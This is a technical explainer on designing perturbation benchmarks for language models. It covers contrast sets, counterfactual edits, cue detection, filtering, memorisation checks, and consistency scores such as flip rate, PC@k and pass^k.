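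The last row illustrates the pair argument. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Based on the percentages, the system got 97 originals and 69 edited sentences right, but both in only 26 of the 150 pairs. It therefore got exactly one right in 114 pairs, or 76%. If its answers within each pair had been independent, it would have got both right about 30% of the time, rather than 17%. It mostly chose an attachment from the first few words, regardless of what followed.

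These systems are all obsolete, and today's models would do far better on most of the datasets. But models still score lower on pairs than on single items, as the paired scenarios built around the car-wash question showed in 2026.

Gardner and colleagues point out that failing a contrast set shows that a model doesn't follow the right rule near the original item, but passing one doesn't confirm that it does, because nobody can write every possible edit.

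### Counterfactually augmented data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used similar edits for training as well as testing. They paid online workers to rewrite film reviews and asked them to reverse the verdict, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers read every rewrite and rejected about 2%.

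Workers also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, changing either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels. Three other workers checked each new pair, and about 9% of the data was dropped. The whole project cost $10,778.

For the reviews, here is the accuracy of a simple word-counting model and of BERT:

| Training data | Word counting: original reviews | Word counting: edited reviews | BERT: original reviews | BERT: edited reviews |
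|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited reviews | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The word-counting model had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. Workers had no reason to change these words when reversing a review's verdict, so in the combined data each word appears about equally often under both labels and no longer helps predict the label. Adding more original reviews didn't have this effect. When trained on 3,400 of them, the model still scored only 54.3% on edited reviews.

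The SNLI edits allow an unusually precise check of the pair arithmetic. Each hypothesis appears with three premises, the original and two rewritten ones, and each premise makes a different label correct. A model that sees only the hypothesis gives the same answer all three times, so it should be right exactly once. One such model, trained on all of SNLI, scored 69.0% with the original premises and 15.4% with the rewritten ones. Its average across the three premises is (69.0 + 15.4 + 15.4)/3 = 33.3%.

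### Templates with recomputed answers

Hand-written edits are slow to produce, and a published set can end up in training data. For problems with a definite method of solution, a program can produce new versions instead. The marble problem becomes a template:

*[Name] had [a] marbles. Yesterday she lost [b] marbles. How many marbles does she have now?*

The program picks a name and two numbers, then computes the answer as a − b. A quick test of the formula is to run the program with the original numbers, 12 and 5, which should give the original answer, 7. GSM-Symbolic, the source of Golsefid's problems, uses templates like this.

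A correct formula doesn't guarantee a good question. Each new version needs three further checks.

**The edited question has a solution.** Maya can't lose 15 marbles if she had only 12, and 12 marbles can't be shared equally among 5 children. Limits on the numbers prevent most of these errors, and people can catch the rest. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of questions that people find easy, had four people try each of 315 candidate questions and dropped the 20% that fewer than three solved. A reviewer also judged whether each wrong answer was due to the person's mistake or a flaw in the question.

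**The edited item has only one answer.** This is harder to guarantee when the edit changes words. *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2025) edits short dialogues that are followed by yes/no questions. One edit changes "all grapefruits are in the playroom" to "some". Whether all of them are there then depends on whether "some" implies "not all", as it usually does in conversation but not in logic. For the handwritten edits, one author worked out the answer and another had to agree. For the larger set, programs made the edits but people still supplied the answers.

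Models can help find ambiguities. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and reworded a puzzle whenever a model gave an unintended but valid answer. Gardner and colleagues warn against putting a model back into the process, but doing so is safer when its answers are used only to fix the wording or the answer key. While grading, Fascendini and colleagues found that some of their altered riddles had valid trick answers, and they accepted those answers.

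The edited problem should be about as hard as the original. Replacing 12 − 5 with 1,203 − 487 tests subtraction more than reading. Keeping the numbers in a similar range helps, as does testing both versions on people. MATH-Perturb makes an exception in one of its two sets, where the edits are designed to make the original solution method fail.

### Number edits and paraphrases in eleven languages

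*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two kinds of edit can work together. Some models in the study could solve grade-school math problems without writing out any reasoning, which they might have done by calculating internally or by recalling memorised answers.

To find out, Liu and colleagues took the problems that each model solved this way in at least one of ten attempts, and made two versions of each. For the first, a program raised one number slightly, usually by 1 or 2, skipping years, ordinals and fractions. For the second, a language model paraphrased the problem, and a program checked that all the numbers were still there. A model that had memorised the answer should often repeat it after the number edit, while a model that calculates should change its answer after the number edit but not after the paraphrase.

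They tested three sizes of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These are the results for the largest and smallest in English and Swahili:

| Model and language | Gives the old answer after a number edit: without reasoning | With reasoning | Correct after a paraphrase: without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| 32B, Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |
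| 7B, English | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 7B, Swahili | 52% | 19% | 45% | 35% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorised some answers but mostly recalculate. The paraphrase results fit this conclusion, but the number edits are weaker evidence than they seem because nobody computed the new correct answers. The score only measures whether a model repeated the original answer, so a model that replied with random numbers would score very well.

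A model that avoids the old answer may still be wrong, as the last row shows. With reasoning, the small model gave the old answer to only 19% of the edited Swahili problems, one of the better results in the table. But it solved only 35% of the paraphrased ones, so many of its new answers were probably just wrong. Ismailov and Asanova's 54% has the same weakness. They ran only the original tests, so a broken program counted as having adapted.

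Other features of the design raise the score. About 10% of the number edits left the correct answer unchanged, so repeating the original answer was correct. Each model also had ten attempts, and one match with the original answer was enough. If an edit changes 12 marbles to 13 and the correct answer from 7 to 8, a model that is bad at mental arithmetic could easily answer 7 once in ten tries.

A template would fix most of this. It makes the new answer known, so each response can be counted as the new answer, the old answer or something else. *MatheMagic* (2025) does part of this for arithmetic problems with changed rules, reporting both accuracy and how often a model gives the answer that would be right under the ordinary rules. Even a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model sometimes gave the old answer after seeing examples of the new rules, though less often than before.

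### Habits, new cues and unnatural text

Someone who writes all the edits for a benchmark tends to make the same few kinds of change. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit each review, and on average both workers changed only about a quarter of the positions that either one changed. This suggests that one person's edits cover a small part of what could have been changed. Using several writers helps, and so does drawing up a list of edit types in advance. Having a second author check the answers, as Vashistha and colleagues did, catches mistakes but doesn't stop a writer from repeating the same kinds of edit.

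Edits can also create new cues. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited film reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. For the sentence pairs, it did little or no better than always guessing "edited". The word-counting model reached 91.2% when trained and tested on edited reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained and tested on originals, so the workers had probably made the verdicts more obvious by adding words like "great" and "bad".

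If every edit turned a "no" into a "yes", a solver could pass by recognising edited text. Benchmark designers can prevent this by editing in both directions, as Kaushik and colleagues did, and by including meaning-preserving edits in every item family. A solver then can't infer an item's answer from the fact that it was edited.

Small edits can also read badly. One of Chen and colleagues' automatic antonym swaps produced the question "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?" Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, and they used a language model to make looser edits that read more naturally. Sentiment classifiers improved when trained on these edits, in some settings more than when trained on hand-written ones. In a test, however, the pair argument holds only if the cue stays the same, which is less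 likely the more an edit changes. A small edit that a person has revised to read naturally is therefore the better compromise for testing.

A model may also take an odd edit for a typo and answer the question it thinks the user meant, which would sometimes be sensible. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), which found that scores often fell by more than half on subtly altered problems, considers this possibility. A designer can guard against it by stating the changed fact in a full sentence or telling the model that the text is correct as written, but even that may not be enough. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* reports a case where the prompt explicitly stated that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, and the model concluded that this statement was a typo.

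## Finding and removing cues that give the answer away

BERT could often tell edited film reviews from the originals, although the editors had not meant to leave any signs of their changes. Nobody would notice such a cue by reading, because each review looks normal and the pattern only appears across hundreds of them. A designer can look for these cues by counting how often each word appears with each answer. The designer can also show a solver too little of each item to work out the answer, and check whether it still gets the answer right.

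### A test for single words

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a strict standard for tests of language understanding, under which no single word should make one label more likely than another. For example, whether "amazing" is praise depends on the words around it, so a model that sees only that word should do no better than chance.

To test a word, count the n items that contain it and find the share p̂ of them that have a given label. If the word carries no information, p̂ should be close to p₀, which is 1/2 for two equally common labels and 1/3 for three. The gap, measured in standard errors, is

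z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Suppose "yesterday" appears in 400 items of a balanced yes/no benchmark, and the answer to 230 of them is "no". Then p̂ = 0.575, the standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, and z = 0.075/0.025 = 3.

About 1 in 740 harmless words would reach z = 3 by luck, so that score is good evidence against "yesterday" if the designer tested no other word. But Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, and about 38 harmless ones could reach 3. They therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which puts the threshold near z = 5.

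| Items containing the word | Items with the more common label | Share | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 2.2 |
| 400 | 230 | 57.5% | 3.0 |
| 4,000 | 2,300 | 57.5% | 9.5 |
| 40,000 | 20,500 | 51.25% | 5.0 |

The test can therefore flag a very common word for a slight imbalance and miss a rare word with a large one. It misses many cues in a small benchmark, where a word that appears in 40 items would need the same label in about 36 of them to reach a score of 5. The formula also assumes that items are independent, but members of an item family share most of their words. A designer can avoid this problem by running the test on one randomly chosen item from each family.

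Collecting more items in the same way doesn't weaken a cue. Gardner and colleagues model a writer who thinks of unbiased items but, when a given word appears with the less expected label, discards the item with probability r and tries again. Of the remaining items with that word, a fraction 1/(2 − r) have the expected label. Discarding about a quarter of the "yes" items containing "yesterday" is enough to produce the 57.5% in the example. As the writer produces more items, that fraction stays the same and z keeps growing.

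In SNLI, the test flagged many ordinary words that earlier searches had missed. "For" and "to" are associated with the label "possibly true", and "there" and "near" with "definitely true". A model trained on SNLI had learned these associations. When given only a single word, it assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for strongly associated words than for weakly associated ones. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in real sentences may differ.

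The same analysis shows how edits can remove a cue. Suppose 60% of reviews containing "horror" are negative, and the editors leave that word alone. If every edit reverses the verdict, 60% of the edited reviews with "horror" will be positive, an equally strong cue in the other direction. If half of the edits reverse it, 50% will be positive, and the word will no longer predict the verdict. The contrast sets fit this pattern. Edits to BoolQ changed the answer a little less than half the time, and almost every word in the edited questions passed the test. In the film reviews, where every edit reversed the verdict, the edited texts had about as many cues as the originals.

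Originals and reversed edits balance each other when a benchmark contains equal numbers of both. Adding one rewording to each family upsets this balance, because "horror" then appears twice with the original verdict and once with the opposite one, and 53% of the items containing it are negative. Each family should therefore have the same number of variants for each answer.

### Whether every correlation is a flaw

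Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, disagrees with this standard, which treats a correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews as just as much a flaw as one between "pizza" and positive reviews. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both words in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive review. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" would also disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza, but "amazing" would probably still predict positive reviews.

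Eisenstein also shows that a word can pass the test and still affect the answer. Suppose half of the positive reviews say "was delicious" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones say "wasn't delicious" and half say "was disappointing". Neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the verdict by itself, but changing either one reverses it. Real text is almost never this balanced, so nearly every word will correlate with the label at least slightly. Someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations matter.

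Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give that person two quantities to consider. For a feature x and a label y:

necessity = P(label would change without x | x is present and the label is y)

sufficiency = P(label would become y with x | x is absent and the label is not y)

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency. The word "not" has high necessity, because removing it often reverses the meaning, but low sufficiency, because adding it doesn't always produce the same label. A model should ignore the director's name, but it needs to use "not" together with the other words in the review.

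These two kinds of feature need different edits. A designer can replace the name with another and check that the answer stays the same. With "not", the designer has to keep the word and change something else so that the answer differs, which may add a new difficulty. Joshi and colleagues compared two tests of the word-overlap shortcut, one using sentence pairs from HANS and the other using pairs from MNLI. In both tests, the paired sentences share most of their words, but the second doesn't follow from the first. RoBERTa scored 56.2% on the HANS pairs and 93.6% on the MNLI pairs, and BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%. The HANS pairs also require models to understand passives and words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so some of the failures on HANS may reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

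Balancing the data also works differently for the two kinds of cue. Joshi and colleagues added a meaningless "!!" to some items, balanced the labels, and trained RoBERTa on either only the items with it or only the items without it. The model did about equally well on both groups. When they did the same with word overlap, the model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap did not predict the label in training. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge, such as synonyms in one and facts about the world in the other.

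Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing can ever remove every such cue. In their four-phrase training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so every z is 0. But a solver can memorise the four word pairs and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing word pairs as well would mean giving each phrase both labels, which leaves nothing to learn. They also argue that people need default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is pleased, and that a fully balanced dataset would remove these too.

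Much of this dispute is about training, where a model should learn from "amazing". But in a test where "amazing" appears only in positive reviews, a model can pass by matching keywords, even though the word is legitimate evidence. Gardner's standard therefore helps decide whether a test lets such models pass, but not whether a model should ignore a word. Since nobody can balance every combination, the designer needs to list the cues the benchmark is meant to rule out.

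### Which invariance to demand

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines what it means for a model to ignore a property that shouldn't matter, such as a film's genre. Let Z be the property, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and all else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

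A meaning-preserving edit is an attempt to produce X(z′) from X(z). This is easy when z is a name but hard when it is a genre, because turning a review of a horror film into the review its author would have written of a comedy means rewriting most of it. Without pairs of X(z) and X(z′), we can only compare a model's predictions across groups of real texts, and the right comparison depends on how the data was generated.

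Suppose first that the label came before the text: a reviewer decides on a star rating and then writes a review that reflects it. Fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than fans of horror, so 70% of the romance reviews might be positive and 40% of the horror reviews. A model that predicted every rating correctly would then give a higher share of positive predictions for romance, and requiring equal shares would force it to make mistakes. The predictions f(X) should have the same distribution across genres Z *among reviews with the same rating* Y, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

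Now suppose the text comes before the label, as when people read product reviews and vote on whether they are helpful. A model has to predict the votes without relying on whether a review is positive (Z). Book reviews may be more positive than others, and book buyers may also vote "helpful" more readily, which would link positivity to helpful votes without either causing the other. The predictions f(X) should then have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews overall, or f(X) ⊥ Z.

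Comparing only reviews with the same number of helpfulness votes would be wrong. If negative reviews tend to get fewer votes, a negative review with as many votes as a positive one probably has another strength, such as clear writing. A model that judges clarity would rightly score it higher, and the comparison would make the model look biased.

SNLI belongs to the first case, because workers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. The comparison within labels can be the right one even when the text came first, if selection rather than a common cause created the link. Both comparisons are weaker than the definition, because a model can pass them and still change its answer on individual texts. A perturbation benchmark with valid edits tests the definition more directly.

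### Showing the solver only part of the item

A partial-input test hides part of each item and lets a solver use whatever it finds in the rest, as the hypothesis-only classifiers did with SNLI. Unlike word counts, it can therefore detect a cue that depends on how several answer options relate to each other.

If a solver succeeds, the part it sees contains information about the answer. As with SNLI, this doesn't show that a model uses that information when it sees the whole item. If the solver fails, a stronger one might still succeed, and there may be cues that need both parts, such as word overlap between the two sentences of a pair. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an extreme case in which the label is 1 when exactly one of two binary digits is 1. Either digit alone gives 50% accuracy, but a solver that sees both can memorise the four combinations.

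Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. All 12 models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. Reasoning before answering significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations when the models saw the question, and in 15 when they saw only the options.

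The models' written reasoning gives some evidence of how they did it. One author sorted 180 traces from three models by strategy, and a second author checked a sample. Some traces relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In another, the hidden question was about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a car engine because the other options were all found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked a glass bottle instead.

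In their traces, the models more often recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or guessed the missing question and answered it. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues argue that this takes real skill and that success without the question isn't always a flaw. However, the models may have seen some of the questions in training, and a written trace may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

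Even skilful guessing is a problem if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model uses the question. A simple defence in a perturbation benchmark is to edit the question but keep the same options in the same order. If both versions of the marble problem offer 5, 7, 12 and 17, a model that uses only the options has no basis for choosing 7 in one version and 17 in the other.

*BenchMarker* automatically distinguishes between guessing strategies. Three strong models try to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The tool reports a shortcut only if the majority answer is right and a judge model finds that the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On a validation set, the judge agreed with people on 82% of items.

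On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts after the check. The 6% figure is probably too low, because a model that had memorised an item would also "guess" its question correctly, and the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. The highest shortcut rate mentioned for benchmarks written by crowdworkers was 23%, for SocialIQA.

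The audit also checked its 12 benchmarks for badly written items, using 19 rules from educational testing. Every HellaSwag item broke at least two rules. Removing all items that broke two or more moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first among ten models, while removing items with shortcuts left the ranking unchanged.

Repairing a benchmark can introduce new problems. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding wrong options written by language models, but the share of items in which a supposedly wrong option was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one item asked how much an atomic number changes, and "does not change" was added as a wrong option even though the answer was "zero".

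### Filtering out easy items

Around 2020, many designers removed cues without identifying them, by deleting the items that a model found easy. The best-known method, AFLite, comes from Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, a benchmark made of paired sentences. In one pair, Robert gets up later than Samuel, so "he" has less time to get ready for school, or more time. Changing that word changes which person "he" refers to. AFLite works as follows:

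1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, then use it to turn each remaining item into a vector.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on random samples of 10,000 vectors, and test each on the items it didn't see.
3. Give each item a score equal to the share of these classifiers that got it right.
4. Delete up to 500 of the highest-scoring items, provided their scores are at least 75%.
5. Repeat until a round deletes fewer than 500.

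This reduced about 47,000 items to 12,282. Some deleted items had a cue that word counts would miss. In one, a monkey plays with balls and ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting, and a solver can choose "balls" by matching the positive word "exciting" to the thing the monkey likes. People scored 94% on the final benchmark, and the best models of the time scored at most 79.1%.

The method removes real cues. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020) applied it to SNLI, and accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. Training RoBERTa on the filtered data, a third of the original size, raised its accuracy from 28.2% to 46.3% on HANS pairs where the second sentence repeats consecutive words of the first but doesn't follow from it.

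But AFLite also deletes items that are easy for the filtering model even without a shortcut. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the filtering with 18 different models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on the remaining MNLI items, where chance is about 33%. The models' ranking depended on the filter, and a model did especially badly when the filter was built from the same pretrained model. The filters also disproportionately kept items whose labels people disagreed about.

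AFLite can also damage perturbation benchmarks by deleting one sentence of a pair and keeping the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining WinoGrande items had lost their partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half. The pair argument doesn't work for an item without its partner, so filtering should keep or delete whole families.

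The extra difficulty from filtering didn't last either. Schwartz and Stanovsky list several filtered benchmarks that larger models soon solved, including HellaSwag, where the best score rose from 47% to 93%. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) accepts the concerns behind filtering but recommends addressing them directly, through consistent labels, enough items for reliable comparisons, and coverage of the abilities that matter.

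### Searching for cues automatically

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava used to test BERT and RoBERTa, produces a list of named cues, whereas filtering leaves no description of what it removed. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Running the program on the whole dataset counts how often the pattern occurs.

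A statistical test then keeps the patterns that predict the same label in two separate parts of the data. The next step is a quick check of whether the model under study relies on these patterns. If a pattern predicts "contradiction", the check uses examples that have the pattern but a different correct label. A model that relies on the pattern will wrongly answer "contradiction" more often on these examples.

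The remaining patterns go through the editing test described earlier, in which removing a cue should lower the model's confidence if the model relies on it. GPT-4o writes the edits, the program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the label is still correct. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

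In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are ten times higher when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". This is one of the dataset's strongest cues, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. The edits also confirmed none of the 13 cues tested on film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because a sentiment classifier is supposed to use words of praise or blame.

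They also ran the search on RewardBench2, which tests whether models can recognise the best of several responses. In its safety section, responses with an apologetic refusal always had the same label. In another section, nine of the ten strongest cues concerned length or formatting rather than particular words. This part of the study didn't test any models, so it shows which shortcuts are available but not whether models take them.

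The search can only find patterns that fit into a short program, so it misses cues such as topic or style. An edit may also remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect of any one pattern is an upper limit. A benchmark designer can still use the first half of the method on a draft, before testing any models.

### Memorised items

A model that has memorized a test item can answer it by recognizing the whole item, without needing a cue in its wording. Word counts and balanced labels won't reveal this shortcut.

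*BenchMarker* estimates the risk by searching for each item on Google and having a language model read the results. Its reported matches were correct 86% of the time, but it missed many that people found by hand. It found 45% of MMLU's items online. Benchmarks taken from school and university exams were especially exposed because study sites and flashcards reproduce their questions.

Finding an item online doesn't prove that a model memorised it. On MMLU, ten models averaged 85% on the items found online and 75% on the rest. Across all 12 benchmarks, however, the averages were 78% and 76%, and on eight of them the models did slightly worse on the online items. Questions found online may also differ in difficulty from the rest.

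An answer-changing edit gives more direct evidence, because a model that has memorised the marble problem may still answer 7 when Maya finds the marbles. A model that always subtracts will also answer 7, so the designer needs another edit to tell the two apart. Changing 12 marbles to 14 in the original problem makes the correct answer 9, which the subtracting model will give, but a model repeating the memorised answer will still give 7.

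Designers can also keep the items private, but this protects them only partly. Testing a model through a company's servers means sending that company the questions. A private item may also closely resemble a public one. For example, a model can answer an unpublished version of a famous riddle from its memory of the original. Keeping items private also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

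When a template is filled with newly drawn numbers, no model can have memorised the answers. But a model that has trained on many problems from the same template about losing marbles can learn to subtract the second number from the first without reading the story. It would get every new draw right, then fail when "lost" is changed to "found". A benchmark therefore needs new templates from time to time as well as new numbers, and some templates should stay private. If a model does much better on the public templates than on private ones of similar difficulty, it has probably learned the public templates. Draws can also differ in difficulty, so models being compared should be tested on the same draw before the designer retires it.

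## Scores for stable behaviour across variants

A model's results on n items with m variants each form a grid with one row per item and one column per variant. The entry cᵢⱼ is 1 if the model answers variant j of item i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The usual scores summarise this grid in different ways, and the choice of score can change which model looks best.

### Accuracy drop and flip rate

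The accuracy drop is the model's accuracy on the originals minus its accuracy on the variants. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After the questions are reworded, it gets 10 of those wrong, correctly answers 8 that it had missed, and changes from one wrong answer to another on 4 more. Its accuracy drops only 2 points, to 78%, but its flip rate, the share of questions on which its answer changed, is 22%.

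accuracy drop = a − b

flip rate = a + b + w

Here a is the share of items whose answers change from right to wrong, b the share that change from wrong to right, and w the share that change from one wrong answer to another. In the first score a and b offset each other, while in the second they add up.

A model's accuracy can stay almost the same when questions are reworded, even though many of its answers change. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when they took its most common result across all versions of each question. The two results differed on 13.9% of the questions, counting a switch between a wrong answer and no answer as a difference. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*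 (2026) reports that rewording had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems that answer questions about images of tissue, but changed 8–23% of their answers.

Some studies count only changes from right to wrong, as a share of the items the model first got right. In the example above, that is 10/80, or 12.5%. This rate ignores gains, so it is above zero even when gains fully offset the losses. Faghih and colleagues also report the reverse rate, the share of initially wrong items that become right, which here would be 8/20, or 40%. The two rates have different denominators, so the higher reverse rate doesn't mean that rewording helped.

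In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead divide accuracy on paraphrases by accuracy on the originals and cap the ratio at 1. A model that falls from 90% to 85% scores 0.94, and one that falls from 10% to 5% scores 0.5, though both lose five percentage points. Gains on some items cancel losses on others in this ratio too.

The flip rate ignores the answer key, so a model that answers 7 to everything gets a perfect zero.

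### Worst-variant accuracy and the all-correct score

With more than two versions of each item, a designer can look for the worst column of the grid or for the rows without a mistake:

worst-variant accuracy = minⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢⱼ

all-correct score = (1/n) Σᵢ Πⱼ cᵢⱼ

Suppose a test has four items with four variants each, and the model answers a different item incorrectly in each variant. Its accuracy is 75% on every variant, so its worst-variant accuracy is also 75%. Its all-correct score is 0% because it answers no item correctly in all four variants.

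Worst-variant accuracy is meaningful when each variant makes the same change to every item, such as putting it in a prompt format that a company would use throughout its product. It means little when paraphrases are written separately for each item, because the third paraphrase of one question doesn't correspond to the third paraphrase of another. The all-correct score works in both cases.

Adding variants can lower both scores but never raise them. Romanou and colleagues sort their edits into groups and report, for each group, the drop under the most harmful edit and the range between the best and worst results. Their word-level group has six edits and the other groups have three each, so it has more chances to produce a large drop. The all-correct score is even more sensitive to the number of variants, because each one gives the model another chance to fail, just as a longer search for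 rewordings that break the model would.

Families should therefore be the same size. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, automatic checks removed invalid paraphrases, which can leave some families larger than others and so harder to pass. The variants also need a careful audit, since one faulty variant can make a model fail a whole family. If 2% of variants have a wrong answer key, about 18% of ten-variant families contain at least one such variant.

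Faghih and colleagues also count the families in which the model gets at least one version right. They treat this score as an estimate of the model's knowledge, and call the difference between it and the all-correct score the reliability gap. Their questions have no answer options, so lucky guesses are rare. If each question had four options and five versions, random guessing would get at least one version right 76% of the time.

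### Agreement with the most common answer

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, measure how far a model agrees with itself. They write k paraphrases of a question x and have the model answer each by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so avoids deliberate randomness. If aᵢ is the answer to paraphrase i, then

PC@k(x) = maxₐ |{i : aᵢ = a}| / k

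PC@10 is the share of a model's answers to ten paraphrases of a problem that match its most common answer. If a model answers 7 to eight paraphrases of the marble problem and 17 to the other two, its PC@10 is 0.8. If it answers 5 to all ten, its PC@10 is 1, the highest possible value, even though every answer is wrong.

Flouro and Chadwick warn against using PC without accuracy. When they asked a small model for the largest planet, it gave Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and other answers, for a PC of 0.20. After they removed about a third of its parameters, it said "the largest planet is the sun" six times out of ten and scored 0.60. One good measure to report alongside PC is the share of families in which the most common answer is correct.

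PC@k also depends on how many answers are possible. It can't fall below 1/k, and on yes/no questions it can't fall below 0.5. A model that answers ten yes/no paraphrases by coin flip will average about 0.62. On open questions, PC@k can understate consistency, because "7", "seven" and "7 marbles" count as different answers unless the scorer converts them to a common form. Flouro and Chadwick attribute part of their model's low score on math problems to answers scattered across formats.

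One paper argues that removing parameters can make a model more stable, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the researchers work for a company that is seeking a patent on the method. In their main test, average agreement rose from 23.8% to 55.9%. In a second test with 50 prompts per subject, agreement rose only from 0.30 to 0.32 on math problems and fell from 0.44 to 0.23 on facts.

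### Repeated attempts

Most models choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The scores so far don't account for this variation. Two that do are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k do. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, where a customer who gets the wrong refund doesn't benefit if another attempt would have worked.

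Suppose a model makes n attempts at an item and c of them are correct. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a (zero if b is larger than a), the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

The second formula gives the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no failure. With six attempts and k = 4, there are 15 such sets:

| Correct out of 6 | pass^1 (same as pass@1) | pass@4 | pass^4 |
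|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |

The formula with combinations is right on average, but some papers use a plug-in estimate, which raises the observed success rate to the power k and is too high on average. For 5 successes out of 6 and k = 4, the plug-in estimate is (5/6)⁴ = 48%, compared with 33.3% from the formula. Figures from different papers therefore aren't always comparable. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks with 20 attempts each, uses a plug-in estimate. It ranks GPT-6 Astra fifth on pass@1, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.6%.

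*Humanity's First Exam* extends both scores to item families by combining the variants j:

family pass@k = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − pass@kⱼ)

family pass^k = Πⱼ pass^kⱼ

If a model makes six attempts at each of the four variants in a family and gets 6, 6, 5 and 6 right, its mean accuracy is 23/24, or 95.8%. Family pass^1, the chance of getting all four variants right with one attempt at each, is 1 × 1 × 5/6 × 1 = 83.3%. Family pass^4, which requires 16 successes in a row, four at each variant, is 1 × 1 × 1/3 × 1 = 33.3%. Family pass@4 is 100%.

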